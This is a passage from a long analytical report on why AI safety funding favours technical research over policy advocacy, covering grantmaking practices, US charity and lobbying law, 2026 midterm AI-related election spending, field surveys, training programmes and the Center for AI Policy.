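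Staff changes would be a better test. In April 2025, Open Philanthropy hired someone Green-Lowe considers a real political expert, and that June Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist. If staff backgrounds matter as much as he thinks, both funders should have since moved more money towards advocacy than funders who made no such hires.

Green-Lowe sent his draft to all five funders before publishing it. Several corrected factual errors, but he says none explained how a team without political experts could judge political groups. One manager objected that public complaints like his make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Green-Lowe acknowledges that funders ask outsiders for advice, but he considers some of those advisers too junior and says grantmakers don't have to record why they ignore the advice.

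A commenter who knew about LTFF's hiring difficulties replied that very few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers. The commenter added that part-timers take just as long to assess but do much less work, and that high salaries make people suspect self-dealing. Green-Lowe asked why the funders couldn't hire experienced staff from ordinary foundations and rely on part-time advisers for technical details. At least one reader of the 2026 posts suggested much the same thing.

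### Scores and judgement

Green-Lowe also thinks funders decide too informally. He had spent five years at HomeBase, which ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Judges scored each application against written criteria, and the organisers published the scores. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Green-Lowe found nobody at the AI safety funders who had made grants outside EA, and he thinks their staff never learned these methods.

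Open Philanthropy lists considerations such as an applicant's record, judgement and cost-effectiveness in its call, but says that staff weigh them "holistically". At LTFF, by contrast, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Others may add their own scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average passes a threshold, which was 2.9 when LTFF described the system. Green-Lowe objects that each score is still one person's overall impression, so averaging would not remove a shared preference for research.

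He would let funders overrule a points total if they wrote down why. He also thinks they can afford to have the scoring designed. By his estimate, Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance alone, and half a per cent of its grants would pay for a couple of people to do the work.

One grantmaker answered that advocates would chase whatever the fund counted, for example by arranging hundreds of meetings with unimportant congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that the fund could also score the quality of the meetings. That is possible, but somebody would have to judge the quality, which would bring back the personal judgement he wanted to limit.

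A deeper difficulty comes from his own argument that funders get almost no feedback in AI governance, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and by then it is too late to learn. Counting flats works because a flat is what a homeless person needs, but the number of meetings held or bills edited may have little connection with safety. If funders gave those counts too much weight, they would also strengthen the bias that worried Claire.

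An LTFF manager once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100 of them. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right, and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe thinks that even a rough estimate would be better than none. If grantmakers can't tell which of two projects is ten times better, he argues, they may as well fund every plausible advocacy group. That follows only if advocacy is clearly the best category, and the estimates were meant to help determine whether it is.

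A written list would still help, though more modestly, because grantmakers would have to say whether they refused an application over doubts about the policy, the people or the price. Applicants could then correct mistakes.

### Refusals without reasons

Open Philanthropy warns in its call that most people who submit a first expression of interest won't receive feedback. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that his organisation declined most opportunities for many reasons, often because another funder was better placed or because the team had other priorities that quarter. He said that people can't tell from a refusal why it was made, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong.

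Other donors still try to guess why a large funder turned a group down. When the largest funders turned down the Center for AI Policy, one commenter was reluctant to support it without a closer look. That caution is generally sensible, because big funders often know things that outsiders don't, such as whether a group has offended officials, and have strong reasons not to say so in public. But if Muehlhauser is right, funders may also turn a group down only because nobody had time.

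Funders also rely on other people's opinions. One of SFF's recommenders told Green-Lowe's group that he was not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. A single poor reference could therefore influence several funders without the applicant ever hearing about it. Funders could reduce this risk without criticising anyone by publishing how many policy and technical proposals they rejected for each reason, including lack of staff time and donors' preferences.

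## Charity law and political spending

US donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) but not to a 501(c)(4), which makes research cheaper to fund than lobbying. Funders could therefore give more to research even if they had no preference for it. How much of the shortage of advocates this explains depends on where the legal limits on lobbying by charities are and how close charities come to them.

### How much a charity may lobby

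Chung (2025) explains the rules in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service report. A 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, but it may lobby as long as lobbying is "no substantial part" of its activities. Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, either by approaching legislators or by urging the public to approach them. Talking to a government department about something other than legislation doesn't count as lobbying, so a charity could argue with the Commerce Department all year about how to inspect chips without using any of its lobbying allowance.

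"No substantial part" has no fixed meaning. Courts have accepted lobbying budgets of between 5 and 20 per cent, but they also consider how much time the charity spends on lobbying and how important lobbying is to its purpose, so a cautious director can't know in advance how much is safe. Most charities can instead choose an expenditure test, which sets a limit in dollars. The limit follows a scale, given in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, that works like tax brackets. Here is the scale for a charity that spends $2 million a year on its charitable purposes.

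| Part of the budget | Share the charity may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total | 12.5% | $250,000 |

The charity may spend only a quarter of its $250,000 limit, or $62,500, on appeals to the public. If it spent $300,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25 per cent tax on the extra $50,000, or $12,500. It would lose its tax exemption only if its lobbying over four years normally exceeded 150 per cent of the limit, which is $375,000 a year for a budget of this size.

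The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million. A charity that spends $50 million a year can therefore spend only 2 per cent of that on lobbying under this test. The test is generous for small policy groups, and they can choose it by filing one form, but Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities had chosen it. The rest have to guess what "substantial" means, and some probably lobby less than the law allows.

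### Foundations and 501(c)(4) groups

Private foundations, which get their money from a few sources such as one family, face stricter rules. According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, they must pay tax if they fund lobbying or try to influence a particular election. The tax on lobbying is 20 per cent of the amount spent, plus another 100 per cent if the foundation doesn't correct the mistake in time.

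A foundation can still support a charity that lobbies. Under the Treasury rules in *Propaganda influencing legislation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), a grant for general support is allowed if the foundation doesn't earmark it for lobbying, even if the charity later spends it on lobbying. For a specific project, the foundation may give up to the amount budgeted for non-lobbying work. If a project costs $200,000 and includes $20,000 of lobbying, one foundation can give $180,000, and the charity has to raise only the remaining $20,000 elsewhere.

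Grants to a 501(c)(4) are harder because the foundation must take "expenditure responsibility". The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes this as making sure that the group spends the money only for the agreed purpose, collecting full reports from it, and reporting to the IRS. The agreed purpose can't be lobbying. A foundation could pay for a 501(c)(4)'s research this way, but most people who give to a 501(c)(4) want it to lobby.

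A 501(c)(4) has much more freedom than a charity. It can lobby without limit, and the IRS lets it take part in elections as long as that isn't its main activity. It doesn't have to disclose its donors publicly. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the limits on charities, reasoning that Congress had only declined to subsidise speech and hadn't stopped anyone from speaking. The court also noted that a group can run a 501(c)(4) for its lobbying and a separate charity for everything else. The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund divide their work this way.

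### What the choice costs a donor

Since 2026, individuals can deduct only the part of their charitable giving that exceeds 0.5 per cent of their income (Greenberg Traurig, *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026*, 2025). For people in the top tax bracket, the deduction now saves at most 35 cents per dollar (Kiplinger, *3 Major Changes to the 2026 Charitable Deduction*).

A donor with an income of $1 million who gives $100,000 in cash to a charity cannot deduct the first $5,000. Deducting the other $95,000 saves $33,250 in tax, so the gift costs the donor $66,750. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $100,000.

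Many people who made money in technology hold shares that have risen in value, and different tax rules apply when they donate those shares. Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016) explains that a donor who gives shares to a 501(c)(4) generally owes no tax on the gain, while a gift of shares to a political committee counts as a sale. *Don't Sell Stock to Donate* (jefftk, 2025) describes the same rules and adds that donors who give a charity shares held for over a year can also deduct the full market value.

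Suppose our donor bought the shares years ago for $20,000 and they are now worth $100,000. If the donor sold them, he or she would owe 23.8 per cent federal tax on the $80,000 gain, or $19,040, and keep $80,960. The table shows how much worse off each gift makes the donor, compared with keeping the cash or selling the shares and keeping the proceeds. It ignores state taxes.

| Recipient of $100,000 | Cost if given as cash | Cost if given as shares |
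|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | $66,750 | $47,710 |
| 501(c)(4) group | $100,000 | $80,960 |
| Political committee | $100,000 | $100,000 |

For the same personal cost, a charity gets about 1.5 times as much as a 501(c)(4) if the donor gives cash, or 1.7 times as much if the donor gives shares. A donor who thinks the next dollar of lobbying does three times as much good as the next dollar of research should still choose the 501(c)(4). If the donor gives only $5,000, none of it is deductible and the tax difference disappears. People who don't itemise their deductions still have some reason to prefer a charity, because there is a new deduction for them (Kraschel and York, 2025, *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*).

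Tax matters more for money the donor has already given away. Many rich people give through donor-advised funds, accounts from which they later recommend grants, and those funds rarely give to 501(c)(4) groups. Employers' matching schemes often exclude these groups too.

### Research that takes a side

Charity law is not a good reason for a policy paper to be vague. Treasury rules exempt "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" from the limits on lobbying. Such work may argue for a position if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion.

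In one example from the rules, a study finds a pesticide extremely harmful, calls a pending Senate bill to ban it a much needed remedy, and names the undecided senators on the committee. The study still isn't lobbying, because it also covers the pesticide's advantages. It would lose the exemption if it told readers to write to those senators. A one-sided fact sheet on the same legislation would also count as lobbying.

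A charity could therefore publish a paper that sets out a complete bill on compute monitoring, with the inspectors, penalties and budget that Jason Green-Lowe found missing, and concludes that Congress should pass it. The charity would have to discuss the bill's costs fairly and distribute the paper to more than one side of the debate. If it wrote the paper mainly for a campaign and sent it out with a request to contact Congress, the cost of the paper could count as lobbying too.

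Helping Congress with drafting is slightly more restricted. A charity's technical advice to a committee doesn't count as lobbying if the committee requests it in writing and the answer is available to all its members. A phone call from one senator's staff doesn't qualify. The charity may still help, but the work might count toward its lobbying allowance.

### Britain and the European Union

British rules have a similar but weaker effect. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission lets charities campaign for changes in the law when this supports their charitable purpose, and it sets no percentage limit on such work. But a charity can't exist for a political purpose or support a party, so some campaigners run two bodies, as Amnesty International does in the UK. The EU has no single charity law, and Germany is one of the stricter countries. In 2019 its highest tax court ruled against the campaign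 network Attac's charitable status because influencing politics was not a charitable purpose in its own right. These rules can also make research easier to fund than advocacy, though a British think tank has less reason than an American one to count its lobbying hours.

### The $100 million comparison

By 2026 some people in EA were urging individual donors to give to 501(c)(4) groups instead of charities. They argued that safety research does little good unless companies have to use it, and that individuals should pay for lobbying because most institutions can't. They noted that the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, spent $310,000.

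Lobbying disclosures support the claim of a large gap, but not the exact figures. The $100 million probably comes from the fees of lobbying firms, which earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first three quarters of 2025. At that rate the total for the year would be about $123 million. But a firm reports one sum per client each quarter and lists the subjects it covered, without dividing the money between them. A hospital chain that lobbied mostly about Medicare and briefly about AI could therefore add its whole fee to the total. The total also leaves out companies' spending on their own lobbying staff. Eight large technology companies reported spending $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, again across all subjects. That is about $320,000 for each day Congress sat, slightly more than the Action Fund spent in the whole year.

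The $310,000 understates what the whole safety side spent, because it covers only one organisation's federal lobbying. It leaves out groups such as ControlAI and Encode, and all the work on California's SB 53. But even if only a quarter of the $100 million was about AI policy, and safety groups together spent ten times as much as the Action Fund, the industry would still have outspent them by about 8 to 1.

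Charity law can't explain why the safety side spent so little. Under the expenditure test, a charity with a budget of $3.2 million could have spent $310,000 on lobbying and kept its tax exemption, and several AI safety charities have larger budgets.

One reader made a related objection to the case for 501(c)(4) groups. Some advocacy organisations, including PauseAI US, are charities and can take deductible gifts, but the reader said nearly all of them were short of money too. If that's true, funders' preferences matter more than the tax rules. When the argument's supporters searched for the word "policy" among the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025, they found only three policy grants, but the search missed grants to GovAI and several others.

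Industry lobbying seems to have stopped some bills, though the side with more money doesn't always win. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to countries such as China. It passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it. The Chip Security Act later passed its House committee unanimously despite the industry's objections.

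### Money for the 2026 elections

Much larger sums went into the November 2026 midterms, mostly through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political network, wants light federal regulation. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In April, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Its federal filings show only $80.8 million, according to the tracker Citation Needed. The difference may be pledges, or money held by affiliates such as Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that doesn't have to name its donors.

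Public First, the rival network, wants stricter AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's 501(c)(4), Public First Action, which opposes "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (quoted in WYSU, 2026). The gift was about 65 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had spent on lobbying the year before. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) links Public First Action to three super PACs.

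The table uses the post-election figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The total for Public First is the group's own figure.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |
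| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These totals are larger than the direct campaign spending in federal filings. Citation Needed finds $37.3 million in direct campaign spending for Leading the Future, so the rest of its total probably includes other costs. The two networks were still small next to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent $166 million.

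It is hard to tell from the election results what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the spending for the Intercept and found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The largest bet on the general election was on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost despite support from two committees in the Leading the Future network (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). Public First's wins are also hard to attribute to its spending, because two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI will do society more harm than good.

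### Policy or influence?

The two networks spent more on the Bores race than on any other, and it concerned a particular law, New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future supported the final version of the act but opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stronger one, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Bores lost the primary in June. That month, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return for their election spending. Bores said the fight had drawn attention to AI.

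The spending in Florida is harder to link to any policy. According to WYSU, Leading the Future funded a committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor. According to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), Public First also ran ads for him because he seemed to oppose a federal law that would override state AI rules. At least one side must have misjudged him, or wanted his goodwill more than a particular policy.

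The networks disagree mainly about whether Congress should override state AI laws, a question specific enough for it to vote on. Public First also helped elect two people with experience writing AI legislation to the House. Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's AI law. If they get good federal bills passed, the election spending will have indirectly produced some concrete policy.

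Some people think donors should give to politicians and political committees before any 501(c)(4). One adviser guessed that such gifts do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups, but published no calculation. If that is even roughly right, the tax costs above hardly matter. But the law caps how much a donor can give a candidate directly. One reader of the newsletter Transformer compared $880,000 in direct gifts with $25 million from super PACs. The direct gifts would need to be about 28 times as effective per dollar to have the same influence.

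Election campaigning for AI safety is no longer neglected, since by its own figures Public First outspent the industry's main network. But the published totals don't show how much Public First spent on the drafting and meetings with officials that Green-Lowe wants. Assuming each advocate costs $200,000 a year, its $63 million would have paid for all 55.75 advocates in his census for more than five years. Most of the money went to a single election instead, and Public First still needs somebody to specify which federal safeguards would be adequate.

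## What people in the field prefer and are trained to do

Whether anyone in AI safety works out those safeguards depends partly on what kind of work people in the field want more of and what they are trained to do. There seems to be no published survey of how they would divide a fixed budget between technical and policy work. The closest is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026. Its respondents were about to attend a small summit that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently strip it of power.

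The organisers listed 14 sub-fields and asked each person to pick up to three that most needed significantly more resources. People most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and China-US relations. Technical safety research ranked tenth, picked by only 15 per cent of the 58 respondents. If everyone had made three picks at random, about 21 per cent would have picked each sub-field.

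These people, at least, don't think technical research is what the field most lacks. But the question was about what to add, so someone who wants technical research to keep most of the money could still pick advocacy, because advocacy has so little now.

Their answers to another question suggest a reason for the preference. Of 59 people, 43 wanted more effort on the risk that a group of people uses AI to take power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average they slightly favoured less effort on the risk that AI takes power for itself, though mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. Technical alignment can't do much about a dictator whose AI obeys him perfectly, so people who worry more about dictators have a reason to want more policy work.

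One reader guessed that the people invited represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject, and complained that the organisers had given attendees memos by prominent insiders. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another reader listed groups outside the main cluster, including MIRI, Pause AI, Anthropic and academics in machine learning. More people from MIRI and Pause AI would probably have raised the vote for advocacy, and more academics might have raised the vote for technical research, so it isn't clear which way the selection tilted the result.

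### Older surveys

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts before a meeting called the Meta Coordination Forum, and 19 replied. Eleven worked on governance and eleven on technical problems, including three who did both. The survey asked which kinds of people the field should try to recruit. The governance group ranked information security experts first and current policymakers second. The technical group ranked security experts and promising PhD students in machine learning equally, with policymakers tied for third. The exact order means little with so few people, but the technical researchers weren't against recruiting for policy.

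Respondents also suggested things the field needed, including "concrete policy proposals", two years before Jason Green-Lowe published his list of orphaned policies. The organisers didn't ask anyone to rate other people's suggestions, so this may have been one person's view.

Other surveys measure preferences between policy and technical work less directly. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 attendees about funding needs, useful skills and the value of different hires. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports how members of the EA movement rate whole causes, such as animal welfare and climate change. Someone who rates AI risk highly could want either more interpretability research or a treaty.

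Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed a larger sample, about 125 people, but all were alignment researchers. Most thought the field was not on track to solve alignment. That could be a reason to train more alignment researchers or to pass a law that slows the companies down, and we can't tell which from this answer. The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were more divided on basic questions than the interviewer had expected, which is a reason not to treat any one of these groups as representative of the field.

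### What the training programmes select for

80,000 Hours has recommended both technical safety research and AI governance as careers for years, so its advice alone doesn't push graduates away from policy. The training places available to them may matter more.

MATS, the programme Ryan Kidd helps run, pairs each trainee with an experienced researcher for a research project. According to figures Kidd gave in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7 per cent among applicants who finished every stage. MATS accepted every would-be mentor in 2022 and 27 per cent for winter 2026. Kidd judges the quality of trainees by their mentors' ratings, the jobs they get and their scores on a programming test. Most trainees now go on to work as what MATS calls "iterators", people who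 are good at running one experiment after another.

A critic in the same discussion claimed that half the trainees could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd thought this was wrong, but agreed that trainees now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, which he considers an improvement. MATS had repeatedly tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people had engaged. The two men may be measuring different things. A programme can get better at finding programmers while its trainees become less interested in strategy, and a programming test doesn't measure the ability to draft laws.

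MATS does train some people for governance, about ten per cohort according to one LessWrong commenter's 2025 estimate. The commenter thought there was little other advanced training, and named Talos Network, which works in Europe, and the Horizon Institute, whose fellows work in places such as congressional offices and federal agencies. ML4Good, which ran a technical bootcamp, was about to switch to governance. The commenter left out GovAI, whose fellows mostly do governance research. Of these programmes, Horizon's comes closest to preparing people for the drafting and persuading that Green-Lowe wants, because its fellows see how officials work.

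What people study also affects whether they apply for technical or policy work. According to a MATS comment on the alignment survey, interpretability was the research interest with the largest share of men, and AI governance the one with the largest share of women. This may be because, according to the comment, people entering physics and software engineering are mostly men and those entering the humanities are mostly women.

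Governance attracts many applicants. GovAI reported 1,300 for its 2026 winter fellowship, according to *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*. To accept the same share of applicants as MATS, GovAI would have had to take 56 fellows, more than the 40 staff Stephen McAleese counted there in 2025. It therefore seems unlikely that young people avoid policy work because they dislike it.

Yet the general view in the memos for the 2026 summit was that the field is short of talent rather than money. Both can be true if the field lacks experienced people. One respondent to the summit survey wanted programmes for people who could start and lead organisations and bring their professional contacts. They thought most existing fellowships served as internships for the big AI companies. Those companies pay far more than non-profits can, so a student who is good at both machine learning and policy has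 a strong financial reason to choose machine learning.

### Why LessWrong members say they avoid policy

In 2025, two LessWrong users asked why governance gets so little attention on the forum, and other members offered explanations. These are self-reports from people who chose to answer on a site with many programmers, so they can suggest motives but can't show how common each one is.

The forum's members disagreed about whether there was a gap. One classified a sample of posts with the forum's AI tag and found that 34 per cent were relevant to governance, with another 12 per cent doubtful. One of the users who had asked the question went through the titles on the same list and counted 12 to 15 per cent. The first included anything with a bearing on policy, while the second counted only posts about policy itself.

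Several explanations concerned skills. One was that the typical reader works in a technical job and votes for what they can judge. One member thought very technical people might be right to keep building the skills they had, but suspected many suffered from learned helplessness about talking to outsiders and could improve with practice.

Others blamed a distaste for politics. LessWrong members have long treated politics as bad for clear thinking, and many distrust institutions. One commenter argued that people on the forum are expected to say what is true even when it does damage, whereas politics rewards those who leave things out, so nobody with good political instincts would post there under their own name. Another replied that deception often backfires and that politicians respond well to blunt honesty. The first commenter answered that the movement's public message already wasn't fully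 honest, since campaigners avoid its stranger ideas about the far future.

The explanation that most weakens the complaint is that people who care about policy have left the forum to join groups such as Pause AI or to write on their own websites, where officials are more likely to read them. The forum's front page would then look technical even if half the field worked in governance. McAleese counted nearly as many non-technical staff as technical ones, which fits this explanation better than a general dislike of policy.

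The separation still causes problems. A lawyer in the discussion had attended a meeting about the EU's code of practice for AI companies and asked how the code might encourage interpretability research. Most of the experts there had never heard of the field.

### Sam Hilton and the missing plans

Advocates' results are hard to measure, which may put off cautious people as well as funders. But Sam Hilton, who advised British officials on long-term policy, argued in *A practical guide to long-term planning* (2021) that funders should support more policy work because it gets feedback much sooner. Researchers who study the far future can work for years without finding out whether they have helped anybody, whereas policy advocates can see how officials react to a proposal. That reaction shows whether anyone can use the proposal, though it doesn't prove that the proposal makes the world safer.

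Hilton found that theorists and policymakers hardly understood each other. Theorists wondered why policymakers ignored them, while policymakers wondered why academics produced nothing relevant. The theorists seemed to him to be overlooking ordinary planning methods. Governments that plan well start with a broadly agreed aim, then set targets that are more detailed for the near term than for the distant future. British law, for instance, requires net zero emissions by 2050. An official committee recommends emissions limits for periods five to fifteen years ahead, and ministers choose policies to meet them. Hilton found very few plans with targets more than about 30 years away.

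For AI, the long-term goal might be that nobody can secretly build a system capable of mass killing. A goal for 2030 might be independent inspectors in every very large data centre, and this year's goal would be a bill that pays for the first twenty. People working on each nearer goal can then see what it is meant to achieve.

Clearer intermediate goals would reduce the doubt that Luke Muehlhauser gave as his reason for funding so little advocacy. Hilton thought that building a consensus on such goals "shouldn't be too difficult", but Muehlhauser's experience suggests that Hilton was too optimistic. There is also less time than he assumed in his examples. The median respondent at the 2026 summit gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033, which leaves time for one or two rounds of targets.

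Academics who work on the long-run future mostly rejected Hilton's suggestions for practical research as intractable, and one said that senior staff had discouraged them from studying how governments already plan. After months of looking for somewhere to do this work, he took a job at an organisation that mainly dealt with nearer-term problems. He offered several innocent explanations, including that the field was young, that useful work might be private and that he might be wrong.

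One commenter replied that concern for the far future is mainly a way of choosing problems, and that most of the benefit comes from choosing well. This is a fair defence of philosophers, but a weaker one of people who have already chosen AI and must decide what to do next.

Hilton wrote that funders were "extremely reluctant" to pay for practical or policy work of this kind, and that staff at several EA organisations had told him the same. *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* describes a funding interview in which he spent an hour answering questions such as whether all policy work was a waste of time. He later added that the fund apparently questioned technical applicants in the same style. He also cited the fund's public reports, which showed almost no policy grants. But someone replying on the fund's behalf explained that nearly all policy applicants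 asked it not to publish anything about them, so it often sent the good ones to private donors. Public grant lists will therefore make policy work look more neglected than it is.

The fund did disclose one grant for policy advocacy, to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which Hilton helped coordinate. Groups like this bring together British MPs and peers from different parties around a subject. They can't pass laws, and they often depend on outsiders to organise meetings and prepare briefings, so a small grant for staff can give a neglected subject a regular place in Parliament. A forum commenter who admitted to bias credited the group with improving British policy on risk management. The commenter linked to both independent reviews and criticism, and it's hard to know what officials would have done without the group. Still, the grant is a counterexample to the claim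 that nobody would fund such a group, and someone had to do work that a research grant wouldn't have paid for.

### Does implementation get less than a tenth?

People who think the field neglects practical work sometimes cite an estimate from a review of the field that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA, commissioned from Michael Dickens and released in September 2025. According to the review's summary, "quick estimates" put funding for implementation below 10 per cent of funding for all research. A forum reader soon quoted this and asked why implementation work was so rarely funded.

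The number has almost no evidence behind it. Rethink Priorities prepared the summary of *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, though Dickens edited the final version. In the main text, Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into research compared with policy and advocacy. For the balance within policy, he cites Green-Lowe's census, which counts people instead of money and leaves out technical research. He had three months for the whole review and no background in policy.

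"Implementation" is also vague here. The summary uses it to mean turning ideas into legal clauses, lobbying for them and communicating with the public. This leaves out the people who would run a testing laboratory or an inspection service once the law had passed.

McAleese's tables allow a rough check, using staff instead of money. They list 79 people at advocacy organisations, 604 technical staff and 201 people at governance research groups. The number of advocates is 9.8 per cent of the number of technical and governance researchers combined, so the guess of a tenth looks about right. But adding the 85 non-technical staff at the British, American and EU government bodies, who put policy into practice, raises the figure to 20 per cent. Public First's $63 million in election spending came after the estimate and would change it again. The estimate is a reasonable guess about advocacy outside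 government in 2025, but not about practical building.

### The case for founders

Kidd argues for builders mainly because he wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. He says the number of researchers that MATS places is growing by only 25 per cent a year, which would multiply it by about six in that time. Tenfold growth would take 33 per cent a year, and hundredfold growth 78 per cent. Mentor applications to MATS were already growing by 50 per cent a year, and trainee applications faster still, so Kidd concludes that the shortage is of programmes and people to start them. Kidd became a builder himself, moving to MATS after training as a quantum physicist, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*.

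This is an argument for building, but mostly for building places for researchers. A founder who doubles the number of interpretability fellows does practical work but also slightly worsens the imbalance between technical research and policy.

Some of the organisations Kidd admires do put safety measures into use. He credits Halcyon Futures, an incubator, with helping to launch the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents. Compulsory insurance was one of Green-Lowe's orphaned policies. To require insurance, a legislature has to know what a policy would exclude and how an insurer would tell a safe system from a dangerous one. A company selling insurance has to answer these questions even without a law, and people drafting one could later use its answers.

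Would-be founders have more sources of support than they did a few years ago. Besides Halcyon, Kidd names Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and the Constellation Incubator, along with programmes at the investors Fifty Years and Entrepreneur First. He also asked large funders to invite applications specifically for new organisations. Coefficient Giving did so in September 2026 with Project Tailwind.

The obvious reply is that researchers are easier to train than founders and cost less when they fail. A trainee at MATS works with a mentor on a defined project, and within months both have a good idea whether the trainee is suited to research. A founder may need years to find out, and will have hired other people in the meantime. Suppose it costs $50,000 to train a researcher and half turn out well, while a new organisation costs $1 million and one in five turns out well. Then each good researcher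 costs $100,000 and each good organisation $5 million, so the organisation has to do as much good as 50 such researchers to be worth the money.

Kidd thinks many do, because one founder can recruit and train hundreds of people. A critic replied that such multipliers are easy to overestimate because it is hard to keep other people working on the right problem. The critic believed that MATS had filled up with mentors whose problems were easy but useless. The critic who doubted Kidd's trainees saw another drawback to growth. Rejected applicants may turn against a field they feel they belong to, or learn to imitate whatever its selectors reward. Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower his standards.

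Failure can also hurt people outside the organisation. Investors in an ordinary start-up can lose only what they put in, which is why they like founders who take risks. One commenter argued that AI safety founders should be more cautious, because a bad safety organisation can do much more harm than wasting its own budget. Kidd answered that a small start-up can hardly make things much worse when so much of the economy is already pushing AI forward. He allowed two exceptions, a new company building the most advanced models and a "toxic advocacy org". The second exception means that his case for founders is weakest when applied to the advocacy groups that Green-Lowe wants more of.

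Another commenter who agreed with Kidd proposed a narrower rule, that people should start an organisation only where no existing one does the job. Someone who wants to do standard interpretability research can join Goodfire, and someone who wants to test models can join METR. By this rule, it would be better to start the specialised drafting organisation that Green-Lowe couldn't find than another laboratory.

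## Three policy organisations compared

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for a strict AI safety law for two years, then ran out of money and laid off most of its staff in 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran it, sees the closure as a sign that funders undervalue advocacy. But Open Philanthropy gave millions of dollars to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another group that lobbies in Washington. And MIRI, which had done technical research for most of its history, moved into policy in 2024 and continued operating.

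### How CAIP grew

Most of what the public knows about CAIP's inner workings comes from two people sympathetic to it. Green-Lowe was asking for donations when he wrote the first part of *An Activist View of AI Governance*. Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at CAIP, published his account after it closed. Williams admits to more mistakes than Green-Lowe, so his account is more useful for understanding what went wrong.

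CAIP launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It hired its first professionals that winter, and much of the volunteer team soon left. Green-Lowe, a product-safety lawyer, had joined to write legislation but ended up also running the organisation, recruiting staff and applying for grants.

CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting a new employee took about 80 hours, while raising that person's pay for a year took about one hour. He hired as fast as he could find suitable people, and CAIP reached ten staff in January 2025, though it averaged about six over its life. The full team cost at least $1.6 million a year, more than 90 per cent of it for salaries and health insurance.

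### What the model bill would have required

The main product of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a complete draft law that members of Congress could adopt in whole or in part. CAIP's *Release* (2024) announced the first version, which would have created a new federal agency to regulate advanced AI. The blogger thezvi went through it clause by clause in *RTFB*. The bill sorted AI systems into four levels.

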